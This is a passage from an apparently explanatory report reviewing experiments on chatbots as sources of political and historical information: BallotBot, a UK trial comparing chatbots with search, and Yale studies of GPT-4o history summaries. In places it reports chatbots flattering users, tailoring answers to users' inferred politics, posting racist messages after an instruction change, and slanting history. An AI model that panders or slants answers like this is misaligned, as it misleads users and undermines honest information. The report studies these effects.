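Ash and colleagues filed a plan, *Ballotbot* (2024), on 10 October 2024, about when the first wave began. It called for around 2,400 participants, but the trial's registry entry, *BallotBot* (2024), lists final groups of 732 each. The smaller sample is one reason the results on voting are so imprecise. The plan also named GPT-4o as the model, but the researchers used GPT-4o mini.

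The plan's main outcomes were immediate and retained knowledge, the time and perceived cost of finding answers, and voting. Only immediate knowledge clearly improved. The researchers had planned to compare questions by difficulty, so the result on in-depth questions is not a chance finding picked from many comparisons. Several of the paper's other positive results are more exploratory. The plan lists confidence as a secondary outcome, but it does not list overconfidence, time spent on people's own questions, or clicks on other measures. The researchers wrote only that they "may" explore splitting the bids by whether people had seen their scores.

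The plan also included a comparison by political preference, but the paper does not report it. This would be the most useful result for contested history, because a bot that taught Democrats and Republicans equally well from the same text would be a better model for a divided audience than one that mainly helped the side that already agreed with it.

### What a guide to a disputed war would need

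BallotBot had an unusually good source text. The California Attorney General's *Answer to Verified Petition for Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), a court filing, explains who writes each part of the guide. The Attorney General writes a title and summary of up to 100 words, which must be "true and impartial". The Legislative Analyst, a separate office, writes an impartial analysis with an estimate of the costs. Supporters and opponents write their own arguments. If several groups on one side submit an argument about a citizens' initiative, the California Elections Code (*2021 California Code*) gives priority to the people who proposed the measure. According to the California Secretary of State's *About Ballot Arguments*, officials can't verify or change these arguments unless a court orders a change.

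In the California Secretary of State's *Prop 32 Raises Minimum Wage. Initiative Statute*, for example, supporters argue that higher pay will boost local spending and create jobs, and opponents reply that the measure "COSTS JOBS". According to a notice at the bottom, no official agency has checked either claim. The Legislative Analyst expected the number of jobs to rise or fall by less than a quarter of 1%. In a sample conversation that Ash and colleagues reproduce, BallotBot attributed each claim to the right side and added the analyst's estimate. It was less careful when the user asked whether lawmakers had considered job losses, answering yes but citing only the opponents' arguments and the analyst's report.

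Even this system doesn't prevent disputes over framing. In 2026 the California Attorney General gave Proposition 39 a title that began "Prohibits citizens from voting unless they present government-issued identification". The measure's backers sued, preferring a description closer to "requires identification to vote". Both wordings describe the same rule. The Attorney General argued that the court should ask only whether the title was false, misleading or likely to create prejudice, not whether another would be better. The judge rejected the backers' petition, as Carroll (2026) reports in *Judge OKs Voter ID Prop 39 ballot language 'manipulated' by Dem foe*. The ruling settled the wording but presumably didn't convince the backers that it was fair.

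A guide to why Palestinians left in 1948 would need a counterpart to each of these parts: a short account of what historians agree on, each side's case in its own words with replies, and an analysis of the evidence by someone both sides trust. It would also need a way to challenge the text, and to revise it when an archive releases a new document.

A ballot measure has two sides because voters can only say yes or no. The dispute about 1948 has at least three, and a two-sided guide would have no obvious place for Morris. It could also create false balance by giving the "orders" account equal space. California's guide can include unchecked arguments partly because the Legislative Analyst's estimate appears beside them. A history guide would need something like that estimate even more, and it would be the hardest part of the guide to get both sides to accept.

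It's also hard to say who could compile it. California's campaigns may dislike a ballot title, but they accept that the state runs the election and that a judge can settle disputes over the wording. No institution has comparable authority with both Israelis and Palestinians. Their governments are parties to the dispute, and the United Nations proposed the partition that preceded the war.

Nongovernmental organizations can also compile the information. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a trial with 2,474 voters in California and Texas. The trial's AI guide used data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan source of election information, and users rated the guide as accurate and unbiased. That is encouraging, but a fluent and slanted guide might earn the same rating. *Designing a Personal Voting Guide* proposes using online deliberation to produce key findings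 and opposing arguments. The public could probably judge whether a history guide was clear and whether it stated their own side's case fairly, but few people could check a claim against military records in Hebrew or Arabic.

The most workable arrangement is probably a panel of historians who disagree. Each would write a case and answer the others, while a separate editor checked quotations and figures against the documents and published any objections beside the text. The panel would have to disclose its funding, or readers would be unable to distinguish it from something like the Hanover Institute. Some governments and advocates would still reject the result, but it could be useful to students and other readers as long as nobody presented it as an agreed history.

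Tests of such a bot would need better questions than BallotBot's quiz had. One in-depth question asked how the minimum wage affects smaller businesses and local communities "according to Proposition 32". The guide contains both the supporters' claim that the measure will benefit local economies and the opponents' claim that it will hurt smaller businesses, but the answer key appears to accept only the first. Participants who chose the second would have lost the point. A similar quiz on 1948 could mark Karsh's explanation as simply right or wrong. It would be better to ask who makes which claim and what evidence they give.

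The bot could also undo the guide's balance, because a one-sided question may retrieve only one side's passages. The designers could prevent this by always adding the matching passages from the other cases and from the analysis. This would make answers longer, and BallotBot was already slower than the guide for looking up simple facts.

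## Chatbots and internet search compared in a British trial

BallotBot was compared with a short official guide, but few political disputes have one. People who want to read about immigration or a distant war are more likely to use a search engine. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, compared chatbots with internet search in a British study by Luettgau and colleagues, last revised in November 2025.

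The researchers surveyed 2,499 UK adults around the July 2024 general election about their use of chatbots for politics. They report that 32% of chatbot users had looked for information relevant to their vote in the week before the election. This group made up 13% of eligible voters, which implies that about four in ten eligible voters used chatbots at all. The 32% may include people who were only following the news, because the researchers asked about the past four weeks and about "UK current affairs or political issues" in general. Their list of topics included Brexit and the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, but not history.

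American figures from 2026 are similar, though the question was different. A poll reported in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) found that 15% of registered voters planned to ask chatbots about politics, and many more were likely to see AI overviews. Most political use is also quite practical. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that requests for information, help with writing or help with documents made up 89.5% of what people typed about politics in the conversations it analysed. Researching a whole issue, as people did in the British trial, is probably a small part of political use.

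### Two issues out of four

The main trial had 1,147 participants, recruited through Prolific, as BallotBot's were. They first rated statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Each person then researched two of these issues, chosen at random, either with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or by searching the internet, and rated the statements again. The two issues a person had not researched served as a control, since ratings can change just because people see the same questions twice.

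Ratings ran from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). For each issue, the paper lists eight true statements and eight false ones, taken from reports by think tanks with differing politics. On this measure, people gained knowledge if they agreed more with the true statements and less with the false ones. For example, someone could gain knowledge by moving from 3 to 5 on the true statement that housing asylum seekers costs at least £8 million a day, or from 6 to 3 on the false statement that most migrants struggle to speak English. The measure does not reward people for becoming readier to agree with everything, because they would gain on the true statements but lose on the false ones.

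However, some of the answers are wrong. The list marks as true that England and Wales have the highest imprisonment rate in Europe, but Poland and Turkey, among others, imprison a larger share of their people. It also marks as true that renewables provide half of UK energy, but they provide about half of the country's electricity and a much smaller share of its total energy. It marks as false that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates, but some researchers did claim this, whether or not they were right. Participants who found the correct answers to these items would have lost points. The mistakes probably affected both groups about equally, but if one tool led more participants to the correct answers on these items, the trial would have understated that tool's advantage.

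A quiz on 1948 would have this problem more often. The statement "Arab leaders told Palestinians to leave" is true of some villages but false as a general explanation of why Palestinians left, and a rating on a seven-point scale can't show which meaning a person had in mind.

AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* found that people's knowledge of all four issues studied increased almost exactly as much when they researched them with chatbots as with internet search.

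### How strong the evidence of "no difference" is

Finding no clear difference between two groups is weak evidence that they are the same. A trial with 20 people would probably have found none either, because it could only have detected a huge difference. Luettgau and colleagues therefore also used a region of practical equivalence, which is a range of differences researchers treat as too small to matter. They compared this region with the interval of differences that the data make credible. If the whole interval lies inside the region, the groups are equivalent for practical purposes. If it lies entirely outside, they differ. If it is only partly inside, the result is inconclusive.

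The region in the British trial ran from −0.05 to 0.05. These numbers are on a logarithmic scale, where a difference of *b* multiplies the odds of choosing a higher rating by e^*b*, so 0.05 raises the odds by about 5%. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was close to zero, but its interval ran from −0.09 to 0.13, beyond the region on both sides.

By the strict rule, the trial did not establish that chatbots and search are equivalent, although the paper's title says that chatbots work "as effectively". The trial was too small to do so. The interval is 0.22 wide and the equivalence region only 0.10, so the interval would not have fitted inside the region even if the estimate had been exactly zero. An interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of participants, so a conclusive trial would have needed at least 5,500 people.

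The result still makes a large difference between the tools unlikely. If half of one group agreed with a statement, a difference at either end of the interval would change that share by only two or three percentage points. Whether this is negligible depends on how much people learned in total. If a session raised the odds of a correct belief by only 10%, a 5% difference in odds between the tools would be half the gain.

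American experiments had similar results. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports two nationally representative experiments, one on US crime rates and one on vaccine safety, that randomly gave people ChatGPT, Google or no help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and were confident in what they had learned, but Google users did not differ substantively on either measure. According to the abstract, engaging directly with ChatGPT also improved comprehension compared with Google, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's conclusion that chatbots are not necessarily more useful than search. The comparison with people who had no help shows that both tools taught people something, so the similar scores don't just mean that neither worked.

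A newer trial used a measure that suits contested topics better. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) asked 194 people to list arguments for and against a proposal, such as banning bottled water or requiring school uniforms, before and after researching it. People using GPT-5 mini added 2.77 new arguments on average and people using a search engine added 2.58, although the researchers had predicted that chatbot users would learn fewer. The quality of their reasoning, scored from 0 to 4, was also nearly the same, at 2.82 for chatbot users and 2.85 for search users.

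This trial was small, and its results are compatible with chatbot users adding anywhere from about 0.4 fewer arguments than search users to 0.8 more. About 70% of participants lived in sub-Saharan Africa, and most had a university degree. But the trial asked people to list arguments on both sides, which is much closer to what a reader of disputed history needs than rating single statements. People who began with strong opinions tended to add fewer arguments and reason less well, whichever tool they used. If that pattern holds for history, the people most involved in a dispute would learn least from either tool.

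Yu and colleagues also describe less reassuring evidence from Melumad and Yun, whose experiments with 10,462 participants found that people who learned from AI summaries developed shallower knowledge than people who searched the web. Others were also less likely to adopt the advice that the summary readers went on to write. A quiz or a count of arguments could easily miss this difference in depth.

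### Time saved

In the British trial, people spent an average of 17.94 minutes on their research with a chatbot and 19.82 minutes with internet search, a difference of 1.88 minutes, or 9%. They learned about as much with either tool. Someone who did this much research every week would save a little over an hour and a half a year by using a chatbot, which is welcome but too little to justify switching tools.

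Chatbots don't consistently save time. BallotBot's users finished their quiz only about 10 seconds sooner than people reading the voter guide. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, chatbot users took 46% longer than the comparison group (479 seconds against 329). They may have found the conversation more engaging or needed the time to read long replies.

Chatbots seem to save the most time on tasks with a definite answer that requires combining several facts. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. With an ordinary search engine, this usually means finding four numbers and doing two divisions. In spring 2023, people who could put the whole question to GPT-3.5 finished faster and with fewer queries than the search group, and were about as accurate when the model's information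 was correct.

But participants relied too much on the chatbot when it was wrong. The last task asked for the cargo space of a 2020 Toyota 4Runner with the rear seats folded down, and the chatbot tended to give the correct figure for the seats up instead. In a second experiment, coloured highlighting of doubtful passages helped people catch such errors. A chatbot could make the same kind of mistake with historical figures, for example by giving the 950,000 names on the United Nations relief lists as the number of Palestinians who lost their homes in 1948. A reader in a hurry would have no reason to doubt it.

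Therefore, a chatbot may well save time for someone who wants to know when Israeli troops expelled the people of Lydda, but there is little evidence that it saves time for someone trying to understand why historians disagree about the refugees.

### A political shift in both groups

The British researchers also asked participants about their opinions, using separate statements such as "Immigration is a good thing for Britain overall". After the participants did their research, their views had moved in a progressive direction by about the same amount in both groups.

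Both the chatbot group and the search group moved to the left, which suggests a cause that both kinds of research share. Without the search group, the shift would have looked like proof that chatbots push people to the left, especially since other researchers have described ChatGPT's own answers as left-leaning. The language models learned from much the same web pages that a search engine finds, so any lean in those pages would affect both groups. Some of the facts that people learned may also support progressive positions. Reading about any problem may make it seem more serious, and on climate change that alone would count as a progressive shift. Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

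A more conservative sample might have shifted less, or more. About 32% of participants in the British trials said they voted Labour and 13% Conservative, and people who had voted to remain in the European Union outnumbered those who had voted to leave by almost two to one. This imbalance doesn't explain why the chatbot and search groups shifted equally.

The equal shift means that a change of opinion after using a chatbot is not enough to show that the chatbot is biased, although both sources could share a slant. Suppose readers became more sympathetic to the Palestinians after asking a chatbot about 1948. The chatbot might have framed the war unfairly, or the readers might have learned about Lydda for the first time. To blame the chatbot in particular, researchers would have to show that an encyclopaedia or a search engine changed similar readers' opinions less.

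An audit of news searches also suggests that the search system can matter more than the language model. Jaidka and Furniturewala, in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, compared Google News with GPT-4o connected to a news database. Both mostly returned left-leaning outlets on American politics, but Google News generally leaned further left. In a side test with about 80 queries, they connected GPT-4o to two search services. With NewsAPI, 72% of the articles came from left-leaning outlets and 22% from right-leaning ones. With Bing, 35% were left-leaning and 57% right-leaning. A company could therefore change its chatbot's apparent politics considerably by switching its search supplier and keeping the same model. ChatGPT's own website returned 55% left-leaning and 6% right-leaning articles, but the researchers had no political label for the other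 39%.

### Instructions to persuade or flatter

In a second British trial, 1,711 people did their research with versions of GPT-4o that had different instructions. One version had no special instructions. The persuasive version had to argue for one side of the issue, chosen at random, using only accurate information. The sycophantic version was given ten of the user's opinions and told to agree with them, flatter the user and treat the user as an expert.

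People's knowledge improved under all three sets of instructions. It is reassuring that a chatbot instructed to please or persuade people did not leave them believing more false statements. This is less surprising for the persuasive version, because it was instructed not to give false information.

That version resembles the two accurate but slanted answers about 1948 given earlier. Luettgau and colleagues' measure would count what a reader learned from either answer as a gain in knowledge, but framing may affect opinions even where it leaves factual knowledge intact. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes Yale experiments that tested this with summaries of historical events. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that larger persuasion experiments have shifted voters' preferences.

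The sycophantic instructions were extreme, but chatbots may be sycophantic without them. *AI Pandering* (2026) reports an audit in which language models posed as users with different politics. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok adapted their answers to the beliefs they inferred from the conversation. Over long conversations about 1948, supporters of each side might therefore receive increasingly different histories.

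Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that people tend to type narrow queries that reflect what they already believe, and that both Google and ChatGPT return narrow answers that reinforce those beliefs. Changing the software to return broader results worked better than trying to change how people search. Participants in the British trial had to research a whole issue that a computer had picked, so they may have asked broader questions than people who want to win an argument.

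### Confidence without knowledge

Jaidka and Furniturewala also tested what people learn from a chatbot. About 920 people in the United States and India took part, in English, Spanish or Hindi. The chatbot ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and used news articles found by either GPT-4o's search or Google News. It acted as a tutor, guiding people through the articles without giving them the answers to a quiz.

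The articles GPT-4o's search found were often a poor basis for learning. *The News with ChatGPT*, apparently an earlier version of the study, covers 592,008 articles retrieved for more than 80,000 political queries in eleven countries. The articles from GPT-4o were less relevant than those from Google News and more often controversial. The main test of relevance was only whether an article mentioned the issue or party in the query. Both systems did worse for low-income countries, and they found almost nothing relevant for Panama and Singapore. A user asking about a disputed event in a country with few online newspapers could expect the same difficulty.

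People who used GPT-4o's results reported learning more but were worse at recognising misinformation, particularly if they had talked to the chatbot. According to the paper's earlier version, women and non-binary people gained more knowledge than men but lost more of their ability to spot false claims. The title of the later version says instead that chatbots can widen gender gaps in political knowledge. Neither finding is secure, because only about 320 participants were women or non-binary, roughly 80 for each of the four ways of receiving the news.

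The quiz was also a weak measure of political knowledge. One question was about which topic was "predicted to be a significant factor for voters in the 2024 election", and the only answer marked correct was climate change. Healthcare and taxes were marked wrong, though journalists had predicted that those would matter too. Another question referred to the "2024 midterm elections", though 2024 was a presidential election year. To do well, people had to remember what the articles said rather than know what was true. In a similar quiz about a disputed war, people would score well by repeating whichever account the search found.

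In a related paper, *Learning Through Dialogue* (January 2026), Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka analysed 397 conversations between 152 people and a Llama 3.1 tutor of the same kind. The chatbot wrote about seven times as many words as the users did. When explanations made up more of its text, users' confidence in their understanding rose more, but their knowledge did not clearly improve.

The researchers argue that explanations help people learn by getting them to think harder. They measured this thinking by counting words such as "think" and "realize" in users' messages. But the estimated effect through such thinking is negative, meaning that more explanation went with slightly less learning. Longer conversations went with greater gains in knowledge mainly among people who wrote reflectively or already felt able to understand politics. The researchers did not randomly vary how much the chatbot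 explained, so these patterns may reflect differences between users. Confused users, for example, may have prompted more explanation.

Rising confidence is a problem if knowledge does not rise with it. In Taylor and Richey's experiments, participants were about as confident after using ChatGPT as after using Google, so the problem isn't necessarily specific to chatbots. Still, a tutor that explains the causes of a war at length might make students more confident in their view without improving it.

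### From 2024's issues to contested history

None of the four British issues was historical, although Covid-19 policy comes close because people were already arguing about decisions made several years earlier. The statements mostly concerned costs, rates and numbers of people. Disputes about history also involve such numbers, but the harder questions are about causes and responsibility, and a think-tank report can't provide the correct answers to those. The trial is therefore decent evidence that a chatbot can teach people the undisputed facts about a contested event roughly as well as search does, but it provides much less evidence about whether they would understand the dispute.

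People rated the statements again immediately after a short session. BallotBot's advantage on its first quiz had almost disappeared a week later, so chatbot and search users who score equally after 20 minutes may not do so after a month. If the shallower learning that Melumad and Yun found also fades faster, search could be better in the long run.

The chatbots in the British trial could not search the web, but most leading ones now can. That difference probably matters more for recent or rare facts than for the broad outline of the 1948 war, which historians had written about at length before these models were trained. Web access doesn't guarantee accuracy, either. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes a test in which models tried to predict professional fact-checkers' ratings on a six-point scale.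 They did poorly even with web search, and much better when researchers gave them carefully chosen evidence. Newer models may do better, but they still depend on what the search finds.

Kylan Rutherford of New York University, interviewed in Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*, describes a trial comparing Google with the AI search engine Perplexity on misinformation. When reliable pages about a false story were scarce, looking it up with either tool could make people more likely to believe it. The increase was much smaller with Perplexity, and almost zero among people who used it well. The British trial could not have detected this advantage for chatbots, because its four issues had plenty of reliable coverage. A little-known massacre may have only a handful of pages about it, some of them from the government that denies it. Sites such as the Hanover Institute's would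 also have their best chance of influencing answers on such topics.

Luettgau and colleagues compared chatbots with internet search without AI, but they acknowledge that most search engines now offer AI-written summaries. Researchers who repeated the trial today would have to either switch the summaries off, which would make the search group unlike most real users, or leave them on, in which case both groups might read AI-written answers. The British result is best understood as a comparison with the kind of search people used before AI summaries became common.

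Many people use both tools rather than choosing one. CNTI's *Chatbots for News* (2026) found that most chatbot users go back and forth between chatbots, search engines, news sites and official sources. In Rutherford's trial, many participants assigned to Perplexity also checked Google, even though this spoiled the experiment, and felt reassured when the two agreed. Checking both is sensible, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Perplexity's answer and Google's first result may come from the same page.

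## ChatGPT and Wikipedia as history texts: the Yale experiments

Researchers at Yale and Rutgers tested AI-written history directly, which the British trial had not done. They asked Americans to read about two twentieth-century events, either in texts written by people or in summaries by GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports what readers remembered, and *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports their views on related political questions. Readers of the AI summaries remembered more facts than readers of Wikipedia did. Their opinions were also slightly more liberal, even when the researchers had not asked GPT-4o for a slant.

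### Two events that few readers knew

The Seattle General Strike began with shipyard workers, who wanted higher pay after wartime wage controls. Other unions stopped work to support them, and about 65,000 people were on strike from 6 to 11 February 1919. A strike committee kept essential services going and ran kitchens. The mayor, Ole Hanson, called the strike an attempted revolution. The shipyard workers did not win a raise. Both papers call the strike the first general strike in the United States, although Philadelphia had one in 1835 and New Orleans in 1892.

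The Third World Liberation Front was a coalition of student groups, most of them organised by ethnicity, that formed in the San Francisco area in 1968. Its members went on strike at San Francisco State College and later at Berkeley to demand courses on the histories and cultures of non-white Americans. Many universities later set up ethnic studies departments as a result.

The researchers wanted events that were important but unfamiliar, so that the quiz would test what people had just read rather than what they remembered from school. They also wanted one protest that failed and one that succeeded. The student protests were closer to current politics because Americans were arguing about campus activism and diversity programmes when the experiments took place in spring 2024.

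### Four versions of each history

For the main experiment, the researchers prepared four versions of each event:

- Wikipedia: the current article, lightly edited to match the AI summaries in length.
- Default: a summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to act as a historian and teacher.
- Liberal: GPT-4o first received questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, with liberal answers filled in. It then wrote the summary.
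- Conservative: the same procedure with conservative answers.

Any slant in the default AI version is latent, while the slant in the other two was prompted. Shu and colleagues describe all the AI summaries as factually accurate, so the versions should differ only in emphasis and wording.

Each participant read about both events in one randomly assigned version, starting with the student protests. The researchers told half of the participants whether a person or an AI had written the texts.

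The two papers probably analyse the same people. They share an ethics approval number, the same four versions and a sample of 1,912, though neither article states this outright. The knowledge paper's participant counts are slightly inconsistent. Its introduction gives 1,907 and its methods section 1,912, but the exclusions it lists leave 1,893 (2,410 recruits, minus 402 who did not finish and 115 who spent less than 30 seconds on a text). The discrepancy is too small to matter much, and the results were similar when the researchers put the fast readers back in. The overlap between the papers matters more. If the participants are the same, the papers report two measurements from one experiment and can't independently confirm each other. An unusually good or unusually slanted GPT-4o summary of the strike would affect both.

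### What readers remembered

Karell and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment, Study 1, about the strike alone, in which 193 people read either a summary by labour historians at the University of Washington or one of about 500 words by ChatGPT, then answered five factual questions. The main experiment, Study 2, had three questions about each event. People who read ChatGPT's text scored higher in both studies, with a Cohen's d of 0.48 each time.

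If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, the share of ChatGPT readers who score above the average Wikipedia reader is Φ(d), the area under the standard bell curve to the left of d. For a d of 0.48, this is 68%, compared with 50% if the texts had worked equally well. The groups still overlap a lot, so if one reader were picked at random from each, the ChatGPT reader would have the higher score about 63% of the time (Φ(0.48/√2), ignoring ties). On a six-question quiz with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a d of 0.48 would mean about 0.7 more correct answers on average.

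The two studies produced the same number partly by luck. Study 1 had fewer than 100 people in each group, so its result is compatible with a true effect from about 0.2 to 0.8. Study 2 had nearly 480 people per version and narrows the range to roughly 0.35 to 0.6, which is still a sizeable effect from reading two short texts.

Telling people that an AI had written the text made no clear difference to their scores. If anything, those who were told did slightly better. Readers of the liberal and conservative versions also outscored Wikipedia's readers, and readers of the conservative version scored highest by a small margin. The default version helped people at every level of income, education and digital skill, and it helped men and women about equally. The result for Black participants was positive but unclear, because there were only 115 of them.

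Karell and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's readers remembered more because the text was easier to read. Its sentences were shorter than Wikipedia's, and it scored as more readable on two standard formulas. One of them, Flesch–Kincaid, estimates the American school grade needed to follow a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Cutting the average sentence from 25 words to 18 lowers a text's reading level by 2.7 grades. If plain writing explains the gain, a good editor could produce the same gain by rewriting a Wikipedia article, and a chatbot's main advantage is that it can do this in seconds for any topic. The researchers had too few texts to test this explanation.

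### How fair the quiz was

The design of Study 1 favoured ChatGPT. The researchers gave it the historians' text and had it write the five questions. In a separate session, they gave it the questions and answers and asked for a summary, so that the summary would contain the answers. The historians had written their account without knowing what readers would be asked.

Study 2 chose its questions more fairly. ChatGPT received all the versions of an event and wrote six multiple-choice questions that a reader could answer from any of them. The researchers checked these, kept three, and confirmed that the answers were spread throughout the AI summaries. But ChatGPT had also written three of the four versions. A fact that GPT-4o treats as central may well get its own sentence in GPT-4o's summary, while Wikipedia's editors mention it in passing. Questions by a labour historian, for example on why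 other unions joined the shipyard workers, might have produced a smaller gap.

Shortening the Wikipedia articles made it possible to compare the writing itself, but made the comparison less realistic. Readers of the full article can follow references, look at photographs and read about the aftermath. They may also give up halfway, which would make the chatbot's advantage larger in practice than in the experiment. Because the texts were the same length, the experiment also can't show whether a chatbot saves time, although much of the time people save in real life presumably comes from reading less.

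The design also kept out factual errors. In Study 1 the researchers supplied the key facts, and in Study 2 they checked the questions against every text. The result therefore applies to summaries that get the tested facts right. GPT-4o would not always have done so on its own, and readers probably remember a clearly written false date just as easily as a true one.

Participants answered the questions immediately after reading each text. BallotBot's early lead on in-depth questions had nearly disappeared a week later, and any advantage measured here could fade too. Recalling three facts is also a weak measure of depth of understanding. Melumad and Yun found that people gained shallower understanding from AI summaries than from web search.

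A d of 0.48 is compatible with the British trial, where chatbots and search taught people about equally well, if chatbots write clearer text than Wikipedia does but people who search for themselves can make up the difference. The British participants chose their own pages and could leave a badly written one for a better one, while the Yale participants had to read the text they were given. The Yale participants were also tested on a few specific facts that every version contained, while the British statements covered a whole issue.

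### The shift in opinion

After each text, participants also answered questions about related current issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across both events. The last column uses the same bell-curve conversion as before.

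| Version | Average opinion | Cohen's d compared with Wikipedia | Readers more liberal than the average Wikipedia reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | 50% |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 | 56% |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 | 61% |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 | 45% |

The default summaries raised the average from 3.47 to 3.57, the same change as if one reader in ten had moved a full step towards the liberal end and the other nine had not moved. Shu and colleagues describe this as a change from a moderate stance to leaning towards a somewhat liberal one. That description fits only because 3.47 is closer to 3 on the scale and 3.57 is closer to 4, so it would not fit an equal rise from 3.1 to 3.2.

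The effect would matter more in a closely divided public than for any one reader. If half of Wikipedia's readers would support a particular strike, a shift of this size would bring the share among ChatGPT's readers to about 56%. But the estimate is imprecise. With nearly 480 people in each group, the data are compatible with an effect size (d) anywhere from just above zero to about 0.27.

The default effect is harder to interpret when readers are split by their own politics, because it was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives. The researchers' Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit no effect with how well they fit a range of possible effects, moderately favoured no effect in all three groups.

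An effect can be real overall and still fail to appear in any subgroup, because smaller groups give less precise estimates. If the three groups had been equally large, each would have contained about 160 readers per version, and an experiment of that size would miss a d of 0.14 roughly three times out of four. The Bayesian result depends on the range of effects the analysis allows for, and if that range includes large ones, a true effect of 0.14 can easily look more like zero. By chance, slightly more liberals may also have received the default summaries than received Wikipedia. Comparing readers within each political group would remove that imbalance, but comparing overall averages would not. A larger experiment of the same kind could settle this. For now, the evidence that GPT-4o's unprompted summaries moved opinion is suggestive but not strong.

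The evidence is better for the liberal version, which moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative version had a clear effect only on conservative readers, moving them 0.17 points to the right, and the Bayesian analysis strongly favoured no effect on liberals.

This asymmetry has at least two possible explanations. Liberal readers may have been quicker to notice and resist a slant they disliked, although conservative readers did not resist the liberal version. Shu and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4o may write less convincing conservative history because the instructions work against the model's existing lean. Researchers could separate these explanations by having conservative historians write the same summary. If their version moved liberals, the problem would lie with GPT-4o's writing rather than the readers.

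### Latent and prompted bias compared

Shu and colleagues emphasise that latent bias moved opinion about as much as some prompted bias did. The default version's effect was about as large as the conservative version's, but only half as large as the liberal version's. The difference between the liberal and conservative versions was 0.31 points, about three times the default effect. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore shift opinion considerably more than the model's own lean does, at least with GPT-4o.

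That influence was also easy to obtain. The researchers needed only a set of survey answers to give the history a recognisable slant. They did not have to supply slanted facts about Seattle or dictate the argument. The makers of an advocate's bot could do the same in a few minutes, without a one-sided collection of documents.

Users often can't tell the two kinds of bias apart. Karell and colleagues point to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, whose answers have moved across the political spectrum as the company changed the chatbot's instructions. In July 2025, one such change led Grok to post racist and antisemitic messages. This bias was prompted, but a user who asked an ordinary question and never saw the instructions would have thought Grok normally answers that way.

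In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Daniel Karell, who led the research, describes the effects as modest but warns that they could compound for people who often use chatbots to look up facts. Nobody has tested this. The experiment measured opinions within minutes, and an effect that fades by the next day can't build up much unless the person reads something similar before then. A summary of the Seattle strike and one of the French Revolution may also influence different opinions. The effects are most likely to accumulate for someone who repeatedly asks about the same conflict, such as a student writing a dissertation, though that person would also be reading other sources.

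### How a text can do both

The same summary can leave people better informed and also sway their opinions, because the quiz and the opinion questions depended on different parts of the text.

The researchers chose quiz questions that readers could answer from any of the four versions of the strike, and clear writing helped people remember those answers. The versions also differed in which other facts they included, who acted first in the story, and which adjectives they used, but the quiz didn't measure these differences because the researchers deliberately left them out.

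People can learn facts from either version and still form different opinions, as with the two accurate answers about 1948 given earlier.

Readers of the conservative version had the highest quiz scores and the most conservative opinions. A teacher who judged the four texts by quiz results alone would choose this one, despite its deliberate political slant.

Clear writing may also make a slanted text more persuasive, since readers have to understand an argument before it can persuade them. If the same people took part in both studies, the researchers could check whether those who remembered more facts also changed their opinions more, but neither article reports this. The papers also leave open whether a label reduces the shift in opinion. Labeling a text "written by AI" did not change how much people learned, and it would probably not help much with opinions either, because it doesn't show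 readers which way the text is slanted.

Another complication is that left-wing activists are the main characters in both events, so a plain account of what strikers or students wanted might make readers more sympathetic to them without being slanted. Shu and colleagues also found a generally liberal framing in GPT-4o's default summaries of other events, including anti-union protests and riots against Black Americans. The framing remained liberal when they dropped the instruction to act as a historian and teacher. This makes it less likely that the results for the first two events were a fluke, but the additional events were also about labour and race. A better test would include protests that conservatives tend to admire, such as the Hungarian uprising against Soviet rule in 1956 or California's tax revolt of 1978. If GPT-4o's summaries of those moved readers to the right, the model's summaries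 would be slanted towards protesters rather than liberals.

### Wikipedia as the comparison

Every effect in the table is a difference from Wikipedia. The experiment had no group that read nothing, and the analysis compares only opinions measured after reading. A gap of 0.1 points between the default summaries and Wikipedia could therefore mean that GPT-4o moved readers to the left while Wikipedia had no effect, that Wikipedia moved them to the right, or that both moved them to the left, GPT-4o by a little more. The last is plausible because ordinary internet search also moved people's views to the left in the British trial.

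Karell and colleagues consider Wikipedia reliable, but write that they don't believe any source can be unbiased. They chose it because people use it. They took the latest version of each article, reasoning that heavily revised articles tend to be the most neutral. But they had picked these events partly because they were little known, and articles on little-known events usually attract fewer editors. The researchers also decided what to cut from the articles, so their judgement had some influence on the framing of the "Wikipedia" version.

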